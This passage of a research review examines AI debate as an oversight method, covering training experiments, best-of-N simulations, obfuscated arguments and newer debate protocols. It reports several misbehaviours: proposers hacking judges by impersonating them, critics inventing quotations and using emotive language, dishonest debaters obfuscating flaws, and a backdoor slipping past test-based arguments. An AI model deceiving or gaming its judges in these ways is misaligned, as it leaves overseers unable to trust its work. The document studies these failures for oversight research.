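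Inference-only experiments had shown little sign of this problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a critic to the successful pairings cut the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of correct solutions that they rejected. But that critic was free to agree with the proposer, while the critic that Wells and colleagues trained was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. The difference could therefore be due to the rules as well as the training.

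The team reported a single run of each method and acknowledged that it had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the baseline without a critic. It had predicted that this baseline would finish last, but a baseline with neglected prompts would tend to finish last anyway. The experiment also had no version with an untrained critic, so it can't show that training the critic helped.

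Kenton and colleagues raise another objection. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Some of the improvement might then be the model learning to work within the limit. Training on the true answers would also produce that kind of improvement, so the comparison between methods could still be informative.

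### Simulating training by selection

Arcadia Alignment tested whether the critic needs training at all. The group used best-of-N, which generates many attempts and selects the most successful, instead of changing the models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model scored how likely each solution was to be correct, with or without the critiques and rebuttals. Picking the highest-scoring solution imitates a proposer trained to win, and picking the critique that lowers the score most imitates a trained critic.

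The simulation took more than 52,000 messages and about $500 per question, while Wells and colleagues put the cost of a whole training run, with a much smaller model, at about $250. The simulation's advantage is that researchers can vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately.

Without a critic, selecting more strongly for solutions the judge liked made answers to programming problems less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks, so nearly all the benefit of a critic came from an ordinary prompted one.

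This counts against the training explanation, at least for the critic. Arcadia regards success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success under real training. Taken literally, that view and Arcadia's null result together imply that training the critic is pointless.

The group gives several reasons to doubt that conclusion. It used only 28 questions in its main experiments, and its estimates became noisier as it selected more strictly. Accuracy was already close to its ceiling on two of the tasks. The critics had no private space for reasoning, so they often announced flaws and then withdrew them in front of the judge. Selecting among answers to one question also can't teach a model a trick that works on every question, the way training can.

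The most interesting reason is that the group may not have put enough pressure on the proposer. A stronger critic might start to help only once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one. If so, prompted critics should stop being enough under heavier optimization. Kenton and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which debate with an untrained critic did no better than training without a critic. This fits the explanation, but they give few details, and the models and tasks were different. A proper test would increase the pressure on the proposer within a single experiment.

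Averages may also have hidden some real effects. On five of ten programming problems, better critiques did improve accuracy, usually because they contained a numerical counterexample. But one of Arcadia's examples shows that such gains are weak evidence of the judge's ability. The problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. For a centre with two neighbours, the proposer's formula gives 6. A strong critique gave the right answer as 4, which persuaded the judge to lower the solution's score to zero. The formula is indeed wrong, but so is the critique's arithmetic. The right answer is 5, because the first move from the centre always reaches one neighbour, and reaching the other takes four more moves on average.

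A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post distinguishes two ways extra critiques can help. Averaging the judge's scores over many critiques reduces noise, and choosing the harshest critique puts more pressure on the proposer. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique added very little except on programming problems with rebuttals. A researcher who compared one ordinary critique to the best of ten might therefore attribute to competition a gain that came from taking ten samples.

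### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer and the critic together on harder mathematics problems, using a more capable model (Gemini 2.5 Flash class) for both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems, slightly more than the proposer could at the start, but the proposer soon overtook it.

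The researchers compared debate with two ways of training the proposer alone. These are the highest accuracies that each method reached on problems the model hadn't trained on:

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdicts after debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers, a small gain of two percentage points. The difference after accuracy peaked was more important. Without a critic, the proposer learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30 per cent of the way through training it did this about 90 per cent of the time. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, its approval rate rose, and the proposer's accuracy fell. With debate,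 accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained reliable for much longer.

A developer without the true answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. A method whose accuracy stays near its peak is therefore more useful than the two-point gain suggests. The judge's verdicts also deteriorated less with debate than without it, so this result doesn't depend on the change of measure.

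The researchers calculated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The result is also less certain because they pooled debate runs that used different word limits and prompts.

The speed of training is a more serious concern. To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. If the lower rate made judge hacking develop four times more slowly, that alone would have kept the proposer from reaching the 90 per cent mark by the end of an equally long debate run. Learning speed isn't strictly proportional to the learning rate, though, and the proposers in the debate runs learned enough mathematics to reach a higher peak. Still, a baseline with the same low learning rate would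 show how much of the benefit came from the critic and how much from slower training.

The experiment also tested a prediction about rebuttals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had found that rebuttals made no difference with prompted models, but had not settled whether they help in training. Kenton and colleagues expected a rebuttal to help more when the judge was less able to solve the problems itself. To weaken the judge, they stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, debate with a rebuttal did best, followed by debate without one and then training without a critic. With the normal judge, the rebuttal had no advantage in preliminary runs. This supports the claim that training can reveal benefits that inference-only studies miss.

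The debates were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and the proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues also used the known answers to reward a critic for persuading the normal judge of the *true* verdict, but it improved only slowly. Another critic, rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, learned to do so reasonably well. The model could therefore often distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, but had difficulty convincing the judge.

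DeepMind and Wells and colleagues disagree about whether debate training ruins the judge's verdicts, but they used different models, problems and training methods, and such details can reverse a result. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines a well-known finding that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead their judges. Instead of only blaming the implementation, the critics repaired it and ran the experiment again. On reading-comprehension questions, the finding disappeared with a newer model and minor fixes. After two further bug fixes it reversed, and training greatly improved the models' true performance.

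### The word limit

The length of the critic's messages probably explains part of the disagreement. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, which set no limit on length, the critic's messages grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think it was exploiting the judge's bias towards long messages. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team then limited the critic's visible message to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit, and training became stable. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

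This rescue has some points in its favour. It fits the 2018 proposal, which already described short statements. The exact word limit also doesn't seem to matter much, because results were similar at all three limits. If debate had worked at 100 words but not at 50 or 150, the limit would look much more like it had been chosen to fit the data.

The explanation also makes predictions beyond the failure it was built to explain. If the critic won because the judge favours long messages, then:

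- Adding empty sentences to a prompted critic's attacks on correct solutions should make the judge reject more of them.
- A judge without this bias should stay accurate even when a trained critic can write at any length.
- A limit that works on mathematics should also work on other subjects with the same judge, without further adjustment.

Testing the first prediction would take few resources because it requires no training. The other two matter more, since a developer wants a rule that will work when nobody can check the answers.

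There is already evidence that length is only part of the problem. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. The made-up quotations in the experiment with the weakened judge also fitted within that limit. Wells and colleagues capped each message at 768 tokens (very roughly 550 words), and their critic still won with emotive language. A strict limit may leave less room for such tricks, but the critic is still rewarded for using them.

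Both DeepMind accounts acknowledge that the limit also has a drawback. A critic can point out a wrong sum in 50 words, but it may need several hundred to explain why a plausible step in a long proof fails. If the limit prevents that explanation, the judge may approve subtle errors. The DeepMind experiment was not well suited to measuring this effect, because it scored solutions only by their final answers. A solution with seriously flawed reasoning still counted as correct if its answer was right.

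The limit would be ad hoc if researchers had to choose a new one for every judge and subject, and could find it only by checking the true answers. "Debate works with a suitable word limit" would then predict nothing about a task whose answers are unknown. The explanation would also be weaker if a judge with no bias towards long messages needed the limit just as much. So far the limit has made training stable with one family of models on one kind of problem. It deserves further tests, but defenders can't yet assume that it will work elsewhere.

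### Robust rules or an endless chase

Wells and colleagues ask whether repairs like this will eventually produce a robust protocol, or whether each one will only expose a subtler failure. They blame their critic's behaviour on the rules, which rewarded it only for rejections and let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a spurious attack, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest other protocols or new instructions for the judge. Kenton and colleagues had also tried allowing draws, but in preliminary runs this did no better than training without a critic.

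Each suggestion is sensible but could also give the critic something new to exploit. A critic penalized for attacks the proposer can expose might learn to make attacks too vague to refute. Simultaneous final statements would stop the critic from having the last word, but both sides could then make new claims that nobody has a chance to answer.

How long the repairs continue may depend on what causes judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues wrote that the problem worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", meaning the model being trained. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the gap between judge and policy matters, or only the judge's quality. Wang trained small models on school mathematics with several judges and no critic.

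Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end. But in one planned comparison, the judge in the pair with the larger gap in the judge's favour was fooled 3.5 times sooner, contrary to the gap explanation. Even the strongest Qwen judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Wang tested only 12 combinations and could not formally separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges supervising strong models.

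A rule that protects one judge may still fail to protect another of similar size. Wang took the wrong answers that each judge would originally have rejected and measured what share it came to accept. Among three judges with seven or eight billion parameters, that share ranged from 37 to 85 per cent.

Researchers could test whether new rules are making the protocol more robust or only fixing the latest failure by leaving the rules unchanged while they train for longer, use a stronger critic or change the judge. If the protocol is becoming robust, they should need fewer new rules after each of these changes. If they keep needing just as many, no failure can refute the claim that "debate works once we fix the rules", because each one can be blamed on the rules.

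The repairs also have to be finished before developers use debate on tasks with unknown answers. Researchers knew the right answers in all these experiments, so they could see when accuracy fell or the judge began to reject good solutions. A developer training a model to propose research plans would have no such check, and a critic that had learned to mislead the judge could look like one that was working as intended.

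## Blaming the rules: obfuscated arguments and failed decomposition

Between 2018 and 2020, years before researchers could train models to debate, two groups looked for bad rules by using people in place of AI systems. One group tested decomposition and the other tested debate. The debate group fixed a series of failures in its rules but could not fix obfuscated arguments, which also affect decomposition.

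### Work in ten-minute turns

Ought tested factored cognition by giving each person only a small part of a complex task. Introducing one set of results, Owain Evans said that the experiments used human participants and no machine learning, and were meant to test whether schemes such as debate and amplification are viable. If people can't answer hard questions by dividing them up, there is less reason to expect that a model trained on their answers can.

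Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes two web applications for these experiments. In Mosaic, people divided a question into subquestions, which others could divide again. Relay didn't enforce this structure, so Ought could see how people would choose to split up the work.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes programmers who took short turns on a mathematical problem, each continuing from the previous person's work. Some steps suited this format well, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The aim was to get a sense of how difficult this kind of collaboration is, and this was too loose for any particular number of unsolved problems to count against factored cognition.

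When a relay team fails, a defender of factored cognition can blame the time limit, the knowledge lost at each handover or the programmers' skill. The first two are hard to separate because longer turns mean fewer handovers. An hour of work takes five handovers in ten-minute turns but only one in half-hour turns. The ten-minute limit is an incidental choice, but some loss of context is essential, since factored cognition is about what people can do without seeing the whole problem.

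Participants' skill was also hard to isolate. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, said that its early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research background. He planned to replace these volunteers with contractors and run longer experiments at the same time, so if the results had then changed, nobody could have said whether the people or the extra time made the difference.

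In another series, a judge had to work out what a critic thought of a music album but could read only 650 characters of text. Two experts had read the critic's whole review, and one of them was lying. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* reports on a related task, in which participants judged arguments one step at a time. They caught some false arguments by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps.

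Ought expected better results from more varied evidence, different guidelines and larger trees of steps. Larger trees could easily have backfired. If people judge each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, they get all five steps of an argument right 59 per cent of the time, but all 30 steps of a longer one only 4 per cent of the time. Larger trees help only if the smaller steps are much easier to judge. People would have to judge each step correctly 98 per cent of the time to do as well on 30 steps as on five.

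The three findings listed in the update include no comparison in which only one condition changed, so its suggestions about what had gone wrong were informed guesses. A reader asked whether this was Ought's last report on the subject, having found nothing more recent.

These results are weak evidence against decomposition. If people with ten minutes each had solved very hard problems, that would have strongly supported it. Their failure is much less informative, because Ought used a handful of steps and a real system might use thousands.

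### Judges who had an hour

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates about physics in which people argued before human judges who knew less about the subject. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require careful thought but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

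In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe looking for tactics that let the dishonest debater win, then changing the rules to prevent them. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They also said in advance what would count as a negative result, ideally a clearly described problem showing that debate can't work for some class of questions.

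The team checked early on whether the judges were at fault. It had planned to use Mechanical Turk workers, but they tended to rush. It switched to very able, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The switch changed the judges' ability, motivation and time all at once, so the team couldn't have said which change was responsible if the debates had started to work. Since they didn't, none of these weaknesses can have been the only cause.

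Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the later rules with the problem that each one addressed. These are the main ones:

| What the dishonest debater could do | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer the debate away from weak points | Each side lists its claims, the other side objects, and the next round covers only one disputed claim |
| Change the meaning of a vague phrase to suit the current objection | Cross-examination |
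| Make true claims that together give a false impression | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| Return to the same question again and again | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next topic |
| Exaggerate its confidence and usually get away with it | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |

A debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it shows why the team needed cross-examination. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so water spills over the side of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that of the ice and air together doesn't. The dishonest debater could say it meant the ice alone when the honest debater challenged the increase, and the ice and air together when the honest debater challenged the spill.

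Under the new rule, the honest debater can question a copy of its opponent from the point when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack. It must either commit to one meaning, which exposes the false step, or give inconsistent answers, which the honest debater can show to the judge. Researchers can make such a copy of a language model by removing the later messages. For human debaters, the team proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

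Cross-examination was a good repair. It countered a specific tactic, and in theory it also extends what ideal debaters can establish from PSPACE to NEXP, which most researchers believe is a larger class. Barnes and colleagues said it seemed to help in practice too, but they didn't report accuracy before and after the change.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Elizabeth Barnes ran into the next problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, without friction, both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, suggested that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

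This was an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a number N is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, so both debaters know that it has factors, but not what they are. A search for a factor only has to cover the numbers from 2 to the square root of N, and that range contains exactly one. The dishonest debater says that N is prime because there is no factor in the lower half of the range and none in the upper half. One of these two claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it guesses, the dishonest debater splits that half in two and argues the same way about the two parts.

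In a smaller version of the problem, the range contains 1,024 numbers and each debater has time to test 20 of them. The judge can check any single division without error. The honest debater has about a 2 per cent chance of finding the factor. For any particular step, it can truthfully say only that the step is almost certainly correct.

Suppose instead that the honest debater has a correct proof with 1,024 steps, and the dishonest one says it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge checks 20 steps and finds nothing wrong. The false argument about N would also pass this check about 98 per cent of the time, so the check barely helps the judge tell the two apart.

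The trick works for other subjects because, for any false claim F and any other claim A, exactly one of the statements "A" and "if A, then F" is false. If A is true, the second statement is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion. If A is false, the first statement is the false one. A dishonest debater can choose an A that both debaters think is about 50 per cent likely, then split both statements in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false.

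Barnes and Christiano doubted that the prime-number example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking its own proof. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments had around 30 steps each when less than half written out. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

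This shows that people can construct such arguments, but not how often the problem would arise with AI systems. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Later experiments offer little reassurance if Irving is right that they were too weak to detect the problem.

### Why this failure goes deeper than a weak judge

The judge in the example made no mistakes, so a better judge wouldn't help. Stronger debaters wouldn't help much either, because if both could test 200 numbers instead of 20, the dishonest one could choose a larger N. The honest debater would need to be much stronger than its opponent, but in debate training the two are usually copies of the same model.

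Obfuscation also conflicts with the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The dishonest debater needs only ten splits to lead the debate to a single number, while the honest one may need more than a thousand tests to find the flaw. A null result shows only that something in the experiment went wrong, but Barnes and Christiano could explain step by step how the dishonest debater avoids being caught, and their explanation doesn't depend on anyone being careless, tired or badly trained.

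The same problem affects amplification, which has no opponent. A model may divide a question into subquestions that it can't answer reliably. A supervisor who sees the answers often can't tell them from answers to a good set of subquestions without working through the whole tree. Ought's workers would have faced this difficulty even if they could judge single steps perfectly.

Despite this problem, Barnes and Christiano still trusted arguments short enough to check in full, and arguments robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. But they thought many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. Later theorists have mostly tried to extend debate to as many short or robust arguments as possible.

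### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proposes a protocol that prevents obfuscation by making one debater write out every step. The other debater points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the example, the dishonest debater would have to write out all 1,024 divisions, which it doesn't have time to do. If it could do them, its opponent could too, and would find the false one.

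With this rule, an honest debater needs only a little more time than solving the problem takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not increase with the length of the argument. The researchers also verified a version of their main theorem with the proof checker Lean.

The theorem replaces the assumption of unlimited computing power with three others. The first is that the debaters can write out a complete argument that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, points out that such an argument may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. For example, an expert might recognise a disease at a glance but need hundreds of pages to justify the diagnosis to someone with no medical training.

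The second assumption is that the debaters can accurately predict what people would say about each step. Researchers can check this on real tasks by comparing a model's predictions with people's answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

The third is needed because people don't always agree. Suppose a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one for a serious flaw, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If its opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with the prediction. Small errors in many predictions could add up to a false conclusion. The theorem therefore requires that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number.

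The method saves work only when K is well below the square root of T, the number of steps in the argument, but K can be about as large as T. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. The proof was meant to show that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, not to make it small. Still, a protocol that needs so many answers is far from something a company could use.

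### Betting on the flaw without finding it

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement to write out the whole argument, and the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. The estimator only has to give sensible probabilities for the subclaims, and the prover has to say whether one of them is too high or too low.

In the example, the prover says that N has no factor in the lower half of the range and none in the upper half. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 50 per cent. After another split, it gives each new claim 75 per cent, and after ten splits it gives each one 1,023/1,024. If the prover says that this last probability is too low, it gains 1/1,024 if the claim is true, as it nearly always is, and loses 1,023/1,024 if the claim is false. On average it breaks even, as it also does if it says that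 the probability is too high. The prover therefore can't profit from the lie, even though the estimator never finds the factor.

A dishonest estimator can use much the same method against a correct proof. It can label the conclusion false while giving each of the 1,024 steps a 1,023/1,024 probability of being correct. Each estimate is almost right, so the honest prover gains very little by exposing any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that at each level, if every subclaim has a probability of at most ε of having the wrong answer, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ.

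An argument that needs both of its two subclaims has a ρ of 2, and one that needs all 99 of its subclaims has a ρ of 99. An argument from a majority can be much more stable. If a model's argument is that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrongly counted for the majority to disappear, which gives a ρ of 66/17, or about 3.9.

The protocol is still safe without stability, but this only partly answers Barnes and Christiano, who asked how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol can't tell them apart when the arguments are unstable, so it rejects both.

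Besides stability, the protocol requires the prover to know the answer to every subclaim it uses and training to produce a good estimator. The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but its method for constructing one needs the true answers at each step, so nobody could use it in practice. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Guan and Hou's attempt to train the protocol doesn't show whether a suitable estimator can be learned, because their prover barely changed.

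Researchers can calculate ρ for any argument whose structure is explicit. Finding out whether a stable argument exists for a given question is much harder, since a failed search may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. The physics debates are a discouraging sign, because the honest arguments depended on many steps all being right. But Barnes and Christiano weren't looking for stable arguments, and a prover needs only one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how often such arguments exist in practice.

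An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected it. The correction changed which arguments count as stable, so anyone who tests the stability condition on real tasks should use the definition from the July 2026 revision.

### A limit that new rules can't remove

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, set out these steps:

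1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those whose errors could do the most damage, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of levels, a person checks the last subclaim.

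Bob can catch Alice without knowing which subclaim is false. If her conclusion is wrong, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, so his chance of catching her over d levels is at least 1 in ρᵈ. The table applies this bound to three arguments that have the same structure at every level.

| What each claim needs | ρ | Levels | Subclaims at the lowest level | Minimum chance of catching a false conclusion in one debate |
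|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 subclaims | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| A majority of 99 subclaims, when Alice says 50 are true | 50 | 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 125,000 |
| A majority of 99 subclaims, when Alice says 66 are true | 3.9 | 3 | 970,299 | About 1 in 59 |

For the last argument, about 270 debates would give Bob a 99 per cent chance of catching Alice, even though the full argument contains nearly a million subclaims. For the first argument, checking at random is no better than picking one of the 1,024 final steps.

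This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate because they apply to each question, not just on average, and because honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Bob also checks for stability during the debate, so the protocol doesn't have to assume it. A researcher could count how often honest debaters fail this check on real questions, though Li and colleagues' paper is theoretical and doesn't attempt this.

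The check depends on a rule for combining subclaims, and everyone has to accept that rule beforehand. A rule such as "the conclusion is true if most papers support it" is easy to apply, but most papers on a subject can share the same mistake. The debate could then correctly establish that most papers support a false conclusion. The protocol also assumes that the person who checks the last subclaim judges it correctly.

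Li and colleagues' most important result for the Duhem-Quine problem is a lower bound. They prove that when every level of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any protocol needs a number of queries proportional to ρᵈ to check it reliably. This count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say. Failed experiments can't refute the claim that *some* protocol works, but this theorem covers all protocols, including ones nobody has invented yet. It rules out any efficient way to check fragile arguments if Bob and the judge can learn about the steps only by asking for human judgements one at a time.

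That proviso leaves two ways to avoid the problem. Bob might have some insight into where the flaw is, as an experienced physicist often would, or human judgement might have a structure that a protocol could exploit. Li and colleagues doubt that the standard mathematical techniques for exploiting such structure could be adapted, because these techniques would require something like reading the code that produces human judgements.

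Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) met a similar obstacle in separate work, *How to Avoid Debate*, which uses a single AI system with no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, their method works when a few wrong human judgements wouldn't change the result, or when human judgement has a convenient algebraic structure. Since the method needs a robustness condition even without a second debater, the condition probably reflects how hard fragile arguments are to check, rather than a defect in the rules of debate.

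### Whether the new conditions are progress

A critic could say that these theorems only replace one assumption with another. The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Its successors assume that the argument can be written out in full or that it is stable, so a defender can blame every failure on an argument that was too long or too fragile.

That would be unfair to the theorists, because some real questions do have short or stable arguments, whereas no real system has unlimited computing power. Stability also has a numerical definition, unlike "the judge was too weak", and the theory predicts what should happen without it. An honest debater should win on questions with stable arguments and struggle on those with only fragile ones. If trained debaters did equally well on both, the theory would be wrong about the obstacle.

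The critic is right that the core idea has become narrower. Proofs and computer programs often depend on every step being correct, and they are among the things people most want AI systems to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical claims and keeping debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would help with mathematics but leaves out long informal arguments in which every step matters, such as a plan for keeping a new system under control.

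Another risk is that debaters will make an argument stable by changing the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a programmer who supports a piece of code with many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. This is a sensible way to show that code usually works, but someone who fears sabotage needs to know that the code contains no backdoor at all, and a single hidden line is enough to create one. A model could honestly win the debate about the tests while a backdoor remained.

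## Experiments that would show where the fault lies

Theorists have proved that no protocol can efficiently check certain fragile arguments. No such proof explains most failures in debate research, so researchers need experiments to find out whether the debaters, the judges, the rules or the core idea was at fault.

### Testing an excuse by itself

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor who can't take a patient apart. Mayo accepts the comparison but draws a more hopeful lesson. A doctor can test for strep throat without cutting the patient open or listing every other illness that causes a sore throat. Researchers can likewise test whether a judge follows arguments before they know whether debate works.

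Mayo's standard for checking a claim is the severe test, which the claim would very probably have failed if it were false. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she adds as a minimum requirement that a claim has not passed if people keep it "when little or nothing has been done that would have refuted it".

Suppose a defender of debate says that certain judges can tell sound criticisms from false ones more than 70 per cent of the time. Each judge sees ten criticisms and passes by classifying at least eight correctly. A judge whose true accuracy is exactly 70 per cent would pass this test 38 per cent of the time. With 100 criticisms and the same 80 per cent pass mark, that judge would pass only about 2 per cent of the time, so only the longer test is severe.

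Even if a severe test shows that judges were hurried, for example, a defender must still show that hurry caused the null result. Mayo suggests creating a situation in which the suspected cause has every chance to produce the failure. Researchers could take debates about hidden stories, where debate has beaten consultancy by about ten points, and give the judges much less time. If debate keeps its advantage, hurry becomes a poor explanation for null results elsewhere. A defender may reply that hurry does more harm when judges are reading code, but Mayo would expect the defender to show this.

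She also warns against explaining a failed prediction by searching for something to blame. In her example, a researcher expects a substance to cause lung cancer but finds no extra cases. The researcher then notices that the exposed group took more vitamins and decides that the vitamins cancelled out the harm. Someone who reads failed debates until they find a plausible cause makes the same mistake.

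The philosopher Gregory Wheeler objects that Mayo's method can't show that a main hypothesis is false, because every auxiliary would first have to pass a severe test, which is impossible. His objection is a good reason not to call any experiment a final refutation of debate. But Spescha (2026), in *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, follows Popper in saying that scientists have to stop checking once further doubt is unreasonable. If debate fails after the debaters, judges and rules have all passed good tests, it is reasonable to blame the core idea for now. A defender can still blame another auxiliary, but then has to test it.

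### Replications that change one assumption at a time

Popper noted in a footnote that researchers can get around Duhem's problem by comparing two sets of hypotheses that differ in only one. If experiments refute one set and support the other, the hypothesis that differs is probably at fault. *A Falsificationist Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses in Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2023) turns this idea into a procedure called the Systematic Replications Framework.

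They start from the fact that even a simple psychological experiment tests at least three things together. In a well-known study, people who had read words associated with old age walked away from the laboratory more slowly. The hypothesis was that thinking about a group makes people behave like its members. The experimenters also had to assume that the words made people think about old age, and that stopwatch times measured the effect. Uygun Tunç and Tunç would plan a series of replications:

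1. Repeat the original experiment as closely as possible. A different result suggests that the finding depended on something peculiar to the first laboratory.
2. Keep the words and change the measurement. For example, a later team replaced the stopwatches with sensors.
3. Return to the original measurement and change the way of making people think about old age.

The researchers choose each change to test a plausible alternative explanation, so at the end they can see which assumptions the finding depends on. They can also use the results to apply Lakatos's test. If the hypothesis survives only because its supporters keep restricting it to the few methods that work, the programme is probably degenerating.

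In a debate experiment, researchers can vary the debate itself (the models, their instructions and the rules) or the way they measure its benefit (the judges, the questions and the baseline). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a small series of the latter kind. Besides giving the larger Qwen pairing's speeches to a stronger judge, the team tried both judges with simpler instructions. These are the judges' scores on code:

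| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge, original instructions | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 points |
| Small judge, simpler instructions | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7 points |
| Large judge, original instructions | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3 points |
| Large judge, simpler instructions | 0.820 | 0.839 | 2 points |

The scores after debate hardly changed, so almost all the variation in debate's advantage came from the baseline. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defence of its own work and to trace through an example. The team removed these warnings after noticing that judges sometimes invented faulty counterexamples, and was surprised that the change mostly helped consultancy. If the team had tested only the small judge with the original instructions, debate would have looked much more useful than it does in the other three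 rows.

Oversight researchers can run such a series more easily than psychologists can. They can show the same debate to two judges, or give a model the same question again after erasing its memory of the first attempt. Spescha argues that laboratory scientists control their auxiliaries well because they can build an apparatus in steps and test each part. Social scientists who analyse data often have to choose between many assumptions that seem equally reasonable. Oversight experiments fall between the two, because a team can test a critic separately but still has to choose among many reasonable ways of wording the critic's instructions.

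Other parts of the framework carry over less well. A company may withdraw the model that a team used, which makes a close replication impossible. Trained debaters also adapt to their judge, so changing the judge during training changes the debaters too.

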